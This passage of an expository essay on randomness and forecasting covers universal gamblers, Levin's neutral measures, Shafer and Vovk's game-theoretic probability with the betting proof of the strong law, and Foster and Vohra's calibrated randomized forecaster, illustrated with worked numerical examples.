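Since M contains every rival μ_i with weight 2^-i, M(x) is at least 2^-i × μ_i(x) for every string x. Dividing both sides by the coin's probability 2^-n gives the gamblers' capital, so the universal gambler, whose capital is M(x)/2^-n, always has at least 2^-i times as much as gambler i. If gambler 10 has turned 1 into 1,000,000, the universal gambler has at least 1,000,000/1,024, or about 977. A sequence is therefore Martin-Löf random exactly when the universal gambler's capital stays bounded on it.

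The universal gambler gains from any pattern that a program can describe. In a related game from Bienvenu and colleagues, Alice picks an infinite sequence of bits and Bob, without seeing it, picks a finite string. If Alice's sequence begins with Bob's string, she pays him 2^n, where n is the length of the string. Bob can guarantee himself 1 by choosing the empty string, and Alice can limit his expected winnings to 1 by choosing each bit with a fair coin toss. Suppose Bob picks each string x with probability 2^-K(x), where K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x, in a programming language where no complete program is the beginning of another. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and Bob doesn't play with the remaining probability. His expected winnings are then finite if and only if Alice's sequence is Martin-Löf random. For example, if the shortest program that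 prints the first 1,000 bits of her sequence is 900 bits long, those 1,000 bits contribute 2^1,000 × 2^-900, or 2^100, to his expected winnings.

The universal mixture M is not computable, because the programs in it may raise their lower bounds at any time. The universal gambler is unbeatable up to a constant factor, but it can't place a bet because its stakes can't be computed. Any computable gambler can calculate its stakes, but some other computable gambler does much better. Logical inductors are computable at every finite stage, but their limiting probabilities, which dominate M, are not.

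### Levin asks for the measure

So far we have fixed a measure and tested whether a sequence is random relative to it. In 1976 Leonid Levin, of Kolmogorov's school in Moscow, reversed the question and showed that there is a measure relative to which every sequence is random. Vovk, in *Predictions as statements and decisions*, interprets this result as the existence of an ideal forecasting strategy, whose forecasts no outcomes could discredit.

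To make sense of the question, a test has to work for every measure at once. A uniform test is a function t(ω, P) of a sequence ω and a measure P, with values from 0 to infinity. It has to satisfy two conditions:

- For every P, the average of t(ω, P) is at most 1 when P generates ω.
- A program that receives more and more terms of ω, and closer and closer approximations to the probabilities in P, can produce rising lower bounds that approach t(ω, P).

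The first condition makes t behave like the capital of a gambler who starts with 1, so the 1/C bound holds for it too. Unlike in earlier tests, the gambler's strategy depends on the forecasts. Chernov, Kalnishkan and colleagues make the same distinction for supermartingales in *Supermartingales in Prediction with Expert Advice*. In algorithmic randomness, a supermartingale is a function of the outcomes, with the measure held fixed, while in game-theoretic probability it is a function of both the outcomes and the announced forecasts. Substituting a particular measure's forecasts into the second kind gives the first.

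Trimming also yields a universal uniform test here, one at least as large as any other up to a constant factor. A measure N is neutral if every sequence is random relative to it, meaning that the universal test is finite on every sequence. By Levin's theorem, there is a measure N for which the test never exceeds 1. Gács writes in his *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) that no experimental outcome could refute the hypothesis that such an N generated it.

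### Finding a measure that no sequence refutes

With a single toss, a measure is just a price p for a ticket on 1. Take the bettor from the first section who buys 3 - 5p tickets, and suppose he starts with 1. He ends with

t(1, p) = 1 + (3 - 5p)(1 - p) and t(0, p) = 1 - (3 - 5p)p.

At a price of 0.3 he has 2.05 after a 1 and 0.55 after a 0, so a 1 counts against the forecast. At 0.6, the neutral price for this test, he has exactly 1 after either outcome.

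The second condition on uniform tests excludes bettors who switch between buying and selling too abruptly for any price to stop them, such as the earlier bettor who buys one ticket below 0.5 and sells one at 0.5 or above. Suppose he starts with 1 and the outcome is 0. He ends with 1.5 if the price was exactly 0.5, but only about 0.5 if it was just below. When the price is exactly 0.5, a program that sees ever closer approximations to it can never rule out a slightly lower price, so it can never confirm a lower bound above 0.5 on his final capital. This limit on what programs can do forces a kind of continuity on the bettors.

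The proof for infinite sequences in Bienvenu and colleagues starts with two sequences, ω_1 and ω_2. For each w from 0 to 1, let P be the measure that produces ω_1 with probability w and ω_2 with probability 1 - w. The weighted average of t(ω_1, P) and t(ω_2, P) is at most 1, so at least one of them is at most 1. We can colour w red if the first is at most 1 and blue if the second is, and some values may be both. Then w = 1 is red and w = 0 is blue. By the second condition on tests, a limit of red points is red and a limit of blue points is blue. Since the two colours cover the whole segment, some w must have both colours, and both sequences pass the test there.

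With three sequences, the mixtures form a triangle and there are three colours. Each corner has its own colour, and every point on a side has the colour of one of that side's two ends. If the triangle is divided into small triangles and each of their corners is given one of its permitted colours, Sperner's lemma guarantees that some small triangle has all three colours. As the divisions get finer, such triangles close in on a point where all three sequences pass. The lemma is also the usual way to prove Brouwer's theorem, and the argument works for any finite number of sequences.

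There are uncountably many sequences, so one more step is necessary. For each ω, the measures with t(ω, N) at most 1 form a closed set, meaning one that contains its limits. The space of all measures on 0-1 sequences is compact, so closed sets in it all share a point if every finite collection of them does, and the point shared by these sets is a neutral measure.

Vovk gets the same result from a minimax theorem. Canel, following Adam Day and Joseph Miller, uses Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's theorem to rules that assign a set of points rather than one point. Chernov and colleagues credit Levin with the original form of the lemma behind defensive forecasting, which applies this argument to one round at a time.

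Neutral measures are guaranteed to exist only when the space of outcomes is compact. None exists if each outcome can be any natural number. Given any measure P on the natural numbers, consider a test that pays 2^j, for each positive integer j, on every number n for which the numbers below n have a combined probability greater than 1 - 4^-j. For each j, these n have a combined probability of at most 4^-j, so the average total payment is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which is 1. Yet the payments grow without limit as n increases, so P is not neutral. Adding a point at infinity makes the space compact, and neutral measures then exist.

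### What a neutral measure looks like

A neutral measure N must give positive probability to every computable sequence. If N gave the sequence 1111... probability zero, a gambler who always bet everything on 1 would hold 1/N(x) after a string x of 1s. This amount would grow without bound along the sequence, so the sequence would not be random relative to N. For similar reasons, Canel shows, a neutral measure gives every event at least a constant fraction of the probability that any computable measure gives it. Computable measures include the distribution of any coin whose bias is a computable number.

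Canel calls measures that pass sophisticated tests "somewhat perverse and pathological" because they are so hard to rule out. A neutral measure's forecasts can still improve with evidence, even though a hypothesis that no evidence could refute seems empty. Suppose the measure gives a certain computable sequence a probability of 1/1,000, and that sequence occurs. The product of its prices for the actual outcomes never falls below 1/1,000. Since 2^-10 is less than 1/1,000, at most nine of those prices can be 1/2 or lower, and over time the prices approach 1. The measure avoids refutation because it gives every computable sequence some probability and its forecasts shift towards whichever one occurs.

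### Why nobody can compute one

A computable measure can't be neutral. The proof uses the measure's own program against it, as was done with the slow gamblers above. If N were computable, a program could build a sequence term by term, always choosing a next term whose probability, given the terms so far, is at most 2/3. (The bound is 2/3 rather than 1/2 because the program only has approximations of the two probabilities, which may be almost equal.) N gives the first n terms a probability of at most (2/3)^n, so the whole sequence has probability zero. But a gambler who runs the same program multiplies his money by at least 1.5 in every round.

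N can't be computably approximated from below either. The probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to 1, so lower bounds on the others would give an upper bound on any one of them, and N would be computable. Levin also claimed, in a 1976 paper without proofs, that a lower semicomputable semimeasure can be neutral. In *Uniform test of algorithmic randomness over a general space*, Gács reports that he could not verify every result in Levin's paper, and he shows that under his own definition of a test, a neutral measure can't be semicomputable, even on the natural numbers with infinity added. Levin had imposed further conditions on tests, and Gács thinks a good argument for such conditions might still be found. Whether a neutral semimeasure can be lower semicomputable therefore depends on which tests are allowed.

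Canel, adapting a result of Jan Reimann and Theodore Slaman, proves the stronger result that no single infinite sequence A captures exactly the information in a neutral measure N. Given such an A, a program could compute A from any description of N, and could compute N from A. A program with access to A could then repeat the construction above and produce a sequence of probability zero under N. A uniform test could recover A from N and predict that sequence.

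If a measure fails the universal test at level 1, a program that receives closer and closer approximations to the measure's probabilities will eventually find a string that proves the failure. But no finite amount of checking can confirm that a measure passes.

These obstacles come from requiring one measure to withstand every lower semicomputable test at once. Vovk reports that, for a wide class of forecasting games, a computable forecasting strategy exists if the forecasts have to satisfy only a single computable law of probability.

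## Shafer and Vovk's probability theory based on games

The gamblers in the last two sections needed a probability measure to bet against, which sets a price after every possible run of outcomes. Shafer and Vovk dropped the measure and kept only the prices that Forecaster announces during play. Their book *Probability and Finance: It's Only a Game!* (2001) proves classical theorems such as the law of large numbers by giving Skeptic explicit betting strategies, and *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Probability and Finance* (2019) develops the theory further. They drew on Ville and on the statistician Philip Dawid, who held that a test of a forecaster should use only the forecasts he made and the outcomes that followed.

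### Counting cases and pricing tickets

*How to base probability theory on perfect-information games* (Shafer, Vovk and Chychyla, 2009) traces the two approaches to letters that Blaise Pascal and Pierre Fermat exchanged in 1654. Peter and Paul are playing for 64 pistoles and have equal chances in each round. Peter needs one more win to take the prize and Paul needs two. If they stop now, how much should Paul get?

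Fermat imagined Peter and Paul playing two more rounds whatever happens. Paul takes the prize in one of the four equally likely cases, so he should get 16 of the 64 pistoles. Pascal objected that there are only three cases, because the game ends if Peter wins the next round. He instead worked backwards. If Paul wins the next round, the players are level and his position is worth 32 pistoles. He therefore has an even chance of 0 or 32, which is worth 16. Paul can also turn 16 pistoles into 64 if he wins both rounds, by betting the 16 on himself in the first and the resulting 32 on himself in the second.

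Fermat's counting developed into measure theory. In Kolmogorov's version, a probability model consists of a set of possible outcomes, a collection of subsets of that set, called events, and a measure that assigns each event a probability. Pascal's method starts from the bets on offer, and an event's probability is the price of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

Shafer and Vovk therefore start from a game of perfect information (every player sees every move), such as the forecasting game from the first section. The rules do not specify how Forecaster arrives at his prices or how Reality picks outcomes, and nobody has to supply prices for situations that never arise. This suits theories that cover only part of a process. A genetic model gives the probability that a child of two particular parents inherits a certain variant of a gene, but no probability that those two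 people will have a child. In measure theory, people usually assume that this event has some unknown probability too, whereas in the game Skeptic can't bet on it.

Shafer and colleagues call the game-theoretic approach less developed than measure theory and concede that some subjects, such as ergodic theory, seem inherently to belong to measure theory. The approach also has no single set of axioms that covers every case, because each application needs its own game.

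### Upper probability

The upper probability of an event is the least starting capital from which Skeptic can be sure of having at least 1 if the event happens, without ever risking debt. (More exactly, it is the greatest lower bound of such starting capitals, because there may be no least one.)

Pascal's backward reasoning gives the capital Skeptic needs in order to have 1 if at least one of two tosses is a head, when Forecaster announces 0.5 each time. If the first toss is a head, the event has happened and Skeptic needs 1. If it is a tail, he needs 0.50, which he can stake on a head in the second toss. Before the first toss he therefore needs the average of 1 and 0.50, which is 0.75. He spends 0.25 of this on half a ticket on heads, which leaves him with 1 after a head or 0.50 after a tail.

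Skeptic must start with at least 3/4. At even odds, the average of his final capital over the four possible results equals his starting capital, and he must end with at least 1 in three of them and at least 0 in the fourth. If he were allowed to go into debt, he could start with nothing and finish with 1 in three cases and -3 in the fourth, and every upper probability of this kind would be zero.

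The lower probability of an event is 1 minus the upper probability that it does not happen. Two tails have an upper probability of 1/4, so the lower probability of at least one head is also 3/4. When an event's upper and lower probabilities are equal, Shafer and Vovk call their common value the event's probability.

Upper and lower probabilities can differ when the tickets on offer don't determine an event's probability. Suppose a ticket pays the fraction of the day on which it rains, and Forecaster prices it at 0.5. Skeptic can cover the event that it rains for at least 90 per cent of the day by buying 1/0.9 tickets for 5/9. These tickets pay at least 1 if the event happens, and no cheaper purchase would, so the upper probability is 5/9. The lower probability is zero, because a price of 0.5 is also compatible with rain for exactly half of every day.

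### The strong law of large numbers as a betting strategy

In the forecasting game, the strong law concerns the average difference between outcomes and forecasts,

a_n = ((y_1 - p_1) + ... + (y_n - p_n))/n.

According to the law, a_n approaches zero, so if Forecaster always announces 0.5, the frequency of 1s approaches 1/2. In the game-theoretic version, Skeptic has a strategy that never risks debt and makes his capital unbounded whenever a_n fails to approach zero.

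The proof that Vovk and colleagues take from the 2001 book begins with a Skeptic who suspects that the forecasts are too low. He picks a number ε between 0 and 1/2 and on each round buys ε tickets for every dollar he has, so s_n = εK_(n-1). Each round then multiplies his capital by 1 + ε(y_n - p_n), and

K_n = (1 + ε(y_1 - p_1)) × ... × (1 + ε(y_n - p_n)).

An outcome and its forecast never differ by more than 1, so each factor is at least 1/2 and he can't go broke.

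To see how fast the product grows, take logarithms and use the inequality ln(1 + t) ≥ t - t², which holds for every t between -1/2 and 1/2. With t = ε(y_i - p_i), the squared terms are at most ε² each, and adding up n rounds gives

ln K_n ≥ εn·a_n - ε²n = εn(a_n - ε).

Suppose a_n is at least 2ε on infinitely many rounds. On each of those rounds ln K_n is at least ε²n, so Skeptic's capital is unbounded. If the forecasts are too high instead, he sells ε tickets per dollar, and the same calculation works with the signs reversed.

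Suppose Forecaster announces 0.5 for 1,000 rounds and 600 of the outcomes are 1s. With ε = 0.1, each 1 multiplies Skeptic's capital by 1.05 and each 0 multiplies it by 0.95. He ends with 1.05^600 × 0.95^400, or about 6,350, whatever the order of the outcomes. The general bound is very loose here. Because a_n and ε are both 0.1, it implies only that he hasn't lost money. Most of the slack comes from replacing (y_i - p_i)², which is 1/4 on every round, with 1.

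The choice of ε matters a great deal, as the final capital for three values of ε and three possible totals shows.

| ε | 500 ones in 1,000 | 520 ones | 600 ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.21 | 2.68 |
| 0.1 | 0.29 | 2.12 | 6,350 |
| 0.4 | about 10^-9 | 0.000005 | 556 million |

A Skeptic with ε = 0.4 does best against a large error. But if the frequency of 1s settled at 52 per cent, he would lose nearly all his money and never recover it, even though the forecasts would stay wrong. A smaller ε detects the smaller error, but slowly. No single ε detects every error, because a_n might keep returning to a value too close to zero for that ε to exploit.

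### Mixing strategies

Skeptic avoids choosing by dividing his money among many accounts, as the gambler did against Ville's sequence. For each k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, he puts 2^-(k+1) into an account that buys tickets at rate ε_k = 2^-k and the same amount into one that sells them at that rate. These amounts add up to 1. On each round he combines all the accounts' bets into a single order. Gains are proportional to the number of tickets, so his capital is the sum of the accounts' balances. This sum is finite because no round can multiply an account by more than 1.5.

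If a_n does not approach zero, there is some δ > 0 such that a_n is above δ infinitely often or below -δ infinitely often. For k large enough, 2ε_k is at most δ, and one of the two accounts at rate ε_k would be unbounded if it had started with 1. In the mixture it started with 2^-(k+1), so it holds 2^-(k+1) times as much, which is still unbounded. The other accounts hold at least zero, so Skeptic's total capital is unbounded too.

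When Skeptic mixes strategies, the successful account starts with less money. With 600 ones, a Skeptic who splits his money equally between buying and selling at ε = 0.1 ends with about 3,177, half what he would have had by only buying, because the selling account has shrunk to almost nothing.

The same reasoning gives a basic rule for upper probabilities. If Skeptic can cover one event from a capital of 0.01 and another from 0.02, he can cover both from 0.03 by running the two strategies side by side. Vovk states the rule for countably many events, where the upper probability of their union is at most the sum of their upper probabilities. A similar rule in measure theory follows from an axiom about adding probabilities, whereas this one follows from adding up money. Shafer builds what he calls a quasi-universal strategy by listing the most important failures to guard against and averaging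 the strategies that profit from each. It guards against fewer failures than the universal gambler of the last section, but a computer can run it.

Since Skeptic's strategy works against any opponents, the law still holds if the rules restrict them. Forecaster might have to announce 0.5 every time, or Reality might have to pick outcomes by tossing a coin, so the usual law for coin tosses is a special case. Private information doesn't help Forecaster or Reality defeat the strategy. The strategy has a simple form in which Skeptic's stake does not depend on the current price. Vovk and colleagues later used similar strategies to produce forecasts.

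### "Almost surely" without a measure

An event happens almost surely in measure theory if it has probability one, and in the game if its lower probability is one, which means that its failure has upper probability zero. Skeptic can then start with as little capital as he likes and still reach 1 if the event fails. If he combines infinitely many such strategies, as in the proof of Ville's result, the event's failure makes him infinitely rich.

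But the theorem allows the event to fail. Reality can answer forecasts of 0.5 with a 1 on every round, in which case the average difference a_n stays at 0.5 and Skeptic gets rich. Shafer and Vovk prove that either a_n approaches zero or Skeptic's capital is unbounded, so a prediction about the world requires a reason to rule out the second possibility.

They rule it out with Cournot's principle, which in its older form is that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. Shafer traces the idea to Jacob Bernoulli, whose 1713 book treated a very high probability as "moral certainty". In 1843 Antoine Augustin Cournot compared very improbable events to a heavy cone balanced on its tip, which is mathematically possible but physically impossible. He also argued that probability theory has empirical content only because it rules such events out, a view Ville later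 encountered in Paris. Borel called the principle "the only law of chance", and Fréchet gave it its present name in 1949.

The words "in advance" are essential because any particular record of 1,000 fair coin tosses has probability 2^-1,000, yet one such record always occurs. Shafer and Vovk's version of the principle is the expectation, described in the first section, that Skeptic will not get very rich without risking bankruptcy. For the same reason, someone has to name Skeptic's strategy before the outcomes arrive.

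This is an assumption about Forecaster. Shafer and colleagues allow an objective reading, on which the principle is true of every opponent, and a subjective one, on which somebody merely believes it. De Finetti's version is even weaker and requires only a willingness to make the bets. On any of these readings, no theorem about the game guarantees that a forecaster with a good record so far won't fail tomorrow.

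Statisticians have begun to report a bettor's gains as evidence against a hypothesis. The usual measure, the p-value, is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the hypothesis is true. Aldrich, Dawid and colleagues (2022), in *Probability and statistics*, describe Shafer's alternative, the factor by which someone betting against the hypothesis has multiplied the money at risk. Shafer called this factor a betting score, and others call it an e-value, Vovk and Ruodu Wang's term. Ville's inequality limits how often a true hypothesis gets a high score, even if the experimenter decides when to stop. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, the 2026 paper on test supermartingales, supplies theory for such tests.

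### A law of prices with no probabilities in it

Cournot's principle can have consequences even when nobody has announced a probability. Shafer applies it to share prices, which typically change about 16 times as much over a year of 252 trading days as over a day (16 is roughly the square root of 252). The standard explanation treats daily changes as random and uncorrelated, but Shafer explains the ratio assuming only that no investor can grow very rich without risking bankruptcy.

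Let y_n be the share price after day n, and let Q_n be the sum of the squares of all the daily changes so far. An investor who believes that Q_n will never exceed some number E starts with 1 and holds 2(y_(n-1) - y_0)/E shares on day n, so he buys more as the price rises above its starting point. Adding up his gains gives a capital of

1 + ((y_n - y_0)² - Q_n)/E,

which is at least (y_n - y_0)²/E as long as his belief is correct. If the price moves by 1 every day for 252 days, Q_n ends at 252. Should the price finish 100 away from where it began, this investor has turned 1 into at least 10,000/252, or about 40.

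Another investor bets against the trend. She believes that (y_n - y_0)² will never exceed some number D, and she holds -2(y_(n-1) - y_0)/D shares. If she is right, her capital is at least Q_n/D. For example, if D is 9 and the price moves by 1 every day for 252 days but never gets more than 3 from its starting point, she ends with at least 252/9, or 28.

An average of the two strategies therefore makes money if the price moves much more or much less than the square-root rule implies. Under Cournot's principle, neither should happen. The argument gives only the order of magnitude of the price's movement, and each investor needs a suitable bound in advance. If the bound is wrong, the strategy may not make money, but the investor can still avoid bankruptcy.

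### When the two theories give the same number

Ville had shown that betting and measure theory agree about events of probability zero when Forecaster's prices come from a known rule. In 2009, Vovk proved a much more general agreement for games in which each outcome is 0 or 1 and Forecaster may announce any prices. An event in these games is a condition on the whole record of forecasts and outcomes.

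The game-theoretic value of an event is its upper probability. A forecasting system is a rule that gives a price after every possible string of outcomes. If Forecaster follows such a rule and the outcomes are distributed according to it, the event has an ordinary probability. The event's measure-theoretic value is the least upper bound of these probabilities over all forecasting systems.

Suppose Forecaster must announce a price between 0.4 and 0.6 on each of two rounds, and the event is that at least one outcome is a 1. Of the forecasting systems that obey this restriction, the one that always announces 0.6 makes the event most likely, with probability 1 - 0.4², or 0.84. Skeptic doesn't know the prices in advance, but starting with 0.84 is enough for him to guarantee at least 1 if the event happens. In the first round he buys 0.4 of a ticket that pays 1 if the outcome is a 1. At the worst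 allowed price, 0.6, he then has 1 after a 1 and 0.6 after a 0, and 0.6 is enough to buy a whole ticket in the second round. The event's lower probability is 0.64, its probability when Forecaster always announces 0.4.

The game-theoretic value is always at least as large as the other, and this is easy to prove. Suppose Skeptic can cover an event starting with capital a. Under any forecasting system, his capital is a nonnegative martingale that starts at a, so by Ville's inequality it reaches 1 with probability at most a. The event therefore has probability at most a under every system.

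The opposite inequality is harder to prove. For events that depend on finitely many rounds, Vovk works backwards as Pascal did, but takes the price least favourable to Skeptic at each step. He then extends the result to the analytic sets, a very large class that he says leaves out nothing of practical interest. The two values are equal on all of these sets.

A critic can thus reject a series of forecasts by betting against them, without asking what model Forecaster had in mind. This amounts to rejecting every forecasting system that could have produced those forecasts. Vovk admits that his forecasting systems are somewhat naive, since they respond only to past outcomes, while a meteorologist also looks at temperatures and winds. He adds that the proof still works if Reality sends one of finitely many signals before each forecast.

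### Testing beliefs that change over time

So far Forecaster has priced one round at a time. In *The diachronic Bayesian*, Vovk (2024) studies a Forecaster who each morning announces a probability for every possible sequence of outcomes from that day to the end of the game. The game lasts a fixed number of days, and every probability must be positive.

Textbooks tell such a forecaster to revise his probabilities by conditioning. He discards the sequences that yesterday's outcome ruled out and scales up the rest until they add to 1. Suppose he starts with these probabilities for two days of weather:

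| Day 1 | Day 2 | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rain | Rain | 0.3 |
| Rain | Dry | 0.2 |
| Dry | Rain | 0.2 |
| Dry | Dry | 0.3 |

If it rains on day 1, conditioning gives rain on day 2 a probability of 0.6 (0.3 for rain on both days, divided by 0.5 for rain on day 1). But if new satellite data arrived overnight, a sensible forecaster might now announce 0.9. Vovk considers it hopeless to include in the game's description everything a real forecaster might learn. He also mentions another reason to depart from conditioning, which goes back to Hacking. A forecaster with limited computing power may still be working through old information, so his probabilities may change without any new observation, as they do for someone who finally calculates a digit of π.

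Vovk's game tests such a forecaster without assuming any rule for how he revises his forecasts. Each morning, Skeptic sells yesterday's tickets at the new prices and then buys whatever tickets he likes. Suppose he paid 30 cents for a ticket on rain on both days. It rains on day 1, Forecaster announces 0.9 for day 2, and the ticket is now worth 90 cents. Conditioning alone would have raised its value to 60 cents, so 30 cents of the 60-cent gain come from the rain. The other 30 come from the difference between the new forecast and the conditional probability. Vovk shows that Skeptic's profit always splits into these two parts. If Forecaster does condition, the second part is zero and betting on one day at a time is enough.

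The philosopher David Lewis had defended conditioning with a Dutch book argument, in which a forecaster who revises his forecasts any other way accepts bets on which he might lose and cannot gain. Vovk proves that the need to avoid such bets does not restrict how the announced forecasts follow one another. Any series of forecasts could have come from conditioning in a larger model that contains hidden information, such as the satellite data. Every bet was fair in that model, so no bettor could have had a chance of a gain without risking a loss.

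A bettor can still make a large gain while risking only a small stake. Suppose Forecaster gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.5 every morning, then always raises it to 0.6 the next morning. His probabilities are consistent on each day, and if it rains on 60 per cent of days, his same-day forecasts are also accurate. But a Skeptic who spends all his money each morning on tickets for rain tomorrow and sells them the next morning makes 20 per cent a day, whatever the weather. In 20 days he turns 1 into about 38. He could have lost heavily if the price had fallen, but he could never have owed anything, so his gain counts against Forecaster.

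Vovk also proves an agreement theorem for this game. When the underlying probability models are finite, Skeptic's possible capitals are exactly the nonnegative functions of the forecasts and outcomes that start at 1 and are martingales under every model in which the forecasts are correct conditional probabilities. The test is therefore fair to the forecaster, whatever hidden information he may have used.

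Forecasts that pass these tests are also useful for making decisions. Suppose each day someone makes the decision with the lowest expected loss according to forecasts for the next K days, and each loss is between 0 and 1. Vovk shows that over N days her total loss exceeds that of any other strategy by less than 2√(KN ln(1/ε)), unless Skeptic multiplies his capital by at least 1/ε. For week-ahead forecasts over ten years and ε = 0.01, this bound is about 686, or 0.19 a day, and the daily bound shrinks as N grows.

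The guarantee holds only if K is much smaller than N. If every decision is a guess about the weather on the final day, and the probability of rain that day is 0.4, the best guess every morning is that it will be dry. With probability 0.4, all of those guesses are wrong, and someone who always guessed rain has no losses.

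## Foster and Vohra's calibrated forecaster

Shafer and Vovk's strong law gives Skeptic a way to profit from bad forecasts, but it doesn't give Forecaster a way to make good ones. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra found one in the 1990s, though their standard for good forecasts is weaker than surviving every bettor. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) ask whether a forecast of a 25 per cent chance of rain was wrong if it then rains. One day isn't enough to tell, but a long record shows error if it rains on far more or far fewer than a quarter of the days given that forecast.

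### Measuring calibration

Suppose Forecaster rounds every price to a multiple of 0.1 and has this record after 100 days.

| Forecast | Days | Rainy days if the forecast were right | Actual rainy days | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 50 | 10 | 14 | +4 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 15 | 12 | -3 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 16 | 17 | +1 |

Each forecast value has its own bin, and the gap is the number of rainy days in the bin minus the number the forecast implied. Ignoring signs, the gaps add up to 8 days in 100, so the calibration error is 0.08. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, writes the same quantity as

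K_T = sum over d of (n(d)/T) × |a(d) - d|,

where n(d) is the number of days with forecast d, out of T days in all, and a(d) is the fraction of those days on which it rained. A forecaster is calibrated if this error approaches zero. Forecasts that he seldom uses hardly affect it.

### A Bayesian expects to be calibrated

In 1982 Philip Dawid proved that a Bayesian forecaster must expect to be calibrated. The forecaster starts with a probability distribution over all possible sequences of weather, and each morning he announces the probability of rain given the record so far. His own distribution assigns probability one to the claim that, if he announces 0.7 on infinitely many days, it will rain on about 70 per cent of them.

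The strong law from the last section gives a proof. Suppose Skeptic uses his strategy only on days when the forecast is 0.7. If the frequency of rain on those days does not approach 0.7, his capital is unbounded. His capital is a nonnegative martingale under the forecaster's own distribution, so by Ville's inequality it is unbounded with probability zero.

The theorem is about what the forecaster believes. If his distribution is wrong, he may be badly calibrated even though he gave that possibility a probability of zero.

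### The adversary of Oakes and Dawid

In 1985 David Oakes and Dawid showed that any forecaster who follows a fixed rule will be miscalibrated if it rains exactly when the forecast is below 0.5.

A Bayesian might treat the weather as tosses of a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely at first. After k rainy days out of n, he would announce a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) that it rains the next day.

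| Day | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 4 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 5 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 6 | 3/7 | 1 |

The pattern continues forever, with rain on exactly the days when he announces something other than 1/2. His calibration error is about 0.56 after these six days, and it then falls towards 0.5 but never below it.

Other deterministic rules do no better if Reality makes it rain exactly when the forecast p is below 0.5. On those days the frequency of rain is 1, which differs from p by more than 0.5. On all other days the frequency is 0, which differs from p by at least 0.5. The calibration error is therefore at least 0.5 whatever the forecasts are. Reality can choose the weather before the forecast is announced, because anyone who knows a deterministic rule can compute today's forecast from the record.

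### Forecasting at random

Foster and Vohra's answer was to choose the forecast partly at random. Their theorem, published in 1998, states that for every ε > 0 there is a randomizing forecaster whose expected calibration error is eventually at most ε, whatever the weather. The weather may depend on the forecaster's procedure and the whole record so far, but not on the result of today's random draw. According to Hart, the two had circulated the result in 1991, and several journals rejected it because it "cannot be true".

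Hart found a short proof in 1995, during a lecture Foster was giving in Jerusalem. It begins with an easier game, in which Reality must pick a strategy at the start and show it to Forecaster. The strategy can involve chance and can depend on everything that has happened, but Forecaster can now calculate the probability of rain each morning. He has ten prices to choose from, 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, and he announces the one nearest to that probability. Over 1,000 days, his error has two sources:

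- Rounding changes each forecast by at most 0.05, which adds at most 0.05 to the calibration error.
- Luck makes the number of rainy days differ from the sum of the true probabilities. Each day's deviation averages zero given the past, and its square averages at most 1/4, so over n days the expected size of the total deviation is at most √n/2. The worst case is 100 days at each of the ten prices. That gives 10 × √100/2, or 50 days in 1,000, which adds another 0.05.

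The expected error is therefore at most 0.1. The same calculation with N prices and N³ days gives at most 1/N.

In the real game Forecaster can't see Reality's strategy, but John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that he doesn't need to. The theorem covers games in which two players each have finitely many strategies and may choose among them at random. If Forecaster can answer each of Reality's random strategies with one that keeps the expected error at or below 0.1, then he also has a single random strategy that does so against all of them. The theorem applies here because ten prices, two outcomes and 1,000 days allow only finitely many strategies.

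Hart remarks that this step from "for every" to "there is one" is usually a fallacy, since every child has a mother but nobody is the mother of all children. Random choices make it valid here, as they do in matching pennies, a game where one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. No fixed choice is safe, because an opponent who knows it can win, but a player who tosses the coin has an even chance against anyone.

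Forecaster can make a separate random draw each morning, with odds that depend on the record, instead of drawing his whole strategy at the start. Whether calibration is possible then depends on what each side knows when it acts.

| Game | Forecaster knows | Reality knows | Can Forecaster be calibrated? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First step of Hart's proof | The record and today's probability of rain | The record | Yes |
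| Foster and Vohra's theorem | The record | The record and the odds of each forecast today | Yes |
| Oakes and Dawid's adversary | The record | The record and today's actual forecast | No |

In the first section's forecasting game, Reality moves after hearing the price, as in the last row. Foster and Vohra's theorem depends on changing that rule.

### A procedure simple enough to run

The minimax theorem shows that a suitable strategy exists but does not construct one. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give an explicit procedure for yes-or-no events that needs little more than the gaps.

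Suppose that Forecaster uses multiples of 0.1. He has announced 0.4 on 20 days, of which 10 were rainy, so the gap at 0.4 is +2. He has announced 0.5 on 20 days, of which 7 were rainy, so the gap at 0.5 is -3. Today he announces 0.4 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. These probabilities make the average gap zero, since 0.6 × 2 = 0.4 × 3.

The procedure keeps down the sum of the squared gaps. If he announces a price c with gap G and the outcome is y, this sum changes by

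2G(y - c) + (y - c)².

The second term is at most 1, which matters little in the long run. With the odds above, the first term has an expected value of 0.24 whether or not it rains. If he had announced 0.4 outright, the first term would have been 2.4 in the event of rain. The 0.24 comes from the gap between the two prices, and a finer grid reduces it.

Such a pair of neighbouring prices always exists unless some gap is zero. The gap at a price of 0 can't be negative, because the forecast implied no rainy days, and the gap at a price of 1 can't be positive, so the sign must change from plus to minus somewhere between them. With a grid of spacing 1/N, the long-run error is of order 1/√N. A variant that uses the average error at each price instead of the gap reduces it to 1/(2N).

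Foster and Hart suggest "backcasting" as a better name for this than "forecasting". The forecaster only arranges for today's error to offset past errors, without trying to find out about tomorrow's weather.

### Checking rules

A calibrated forecaster can still miss an obvious pattern. If it rains on every odd-numbered day and only on those days, a forecaster who always announces a 0.5 chance of rain has a calibration error of practically zero. Checking his calibration on the odd-numbered days alone reveals the failure.

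A checking rule decides from the past record whether today counts, as a place selection does, but it may also use today's forecast. In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that for any countable family of checking rules, some randomizing forecaster is calibrated on the days that each rule picks out, whatever the outcomes. The family can include every computable rule.

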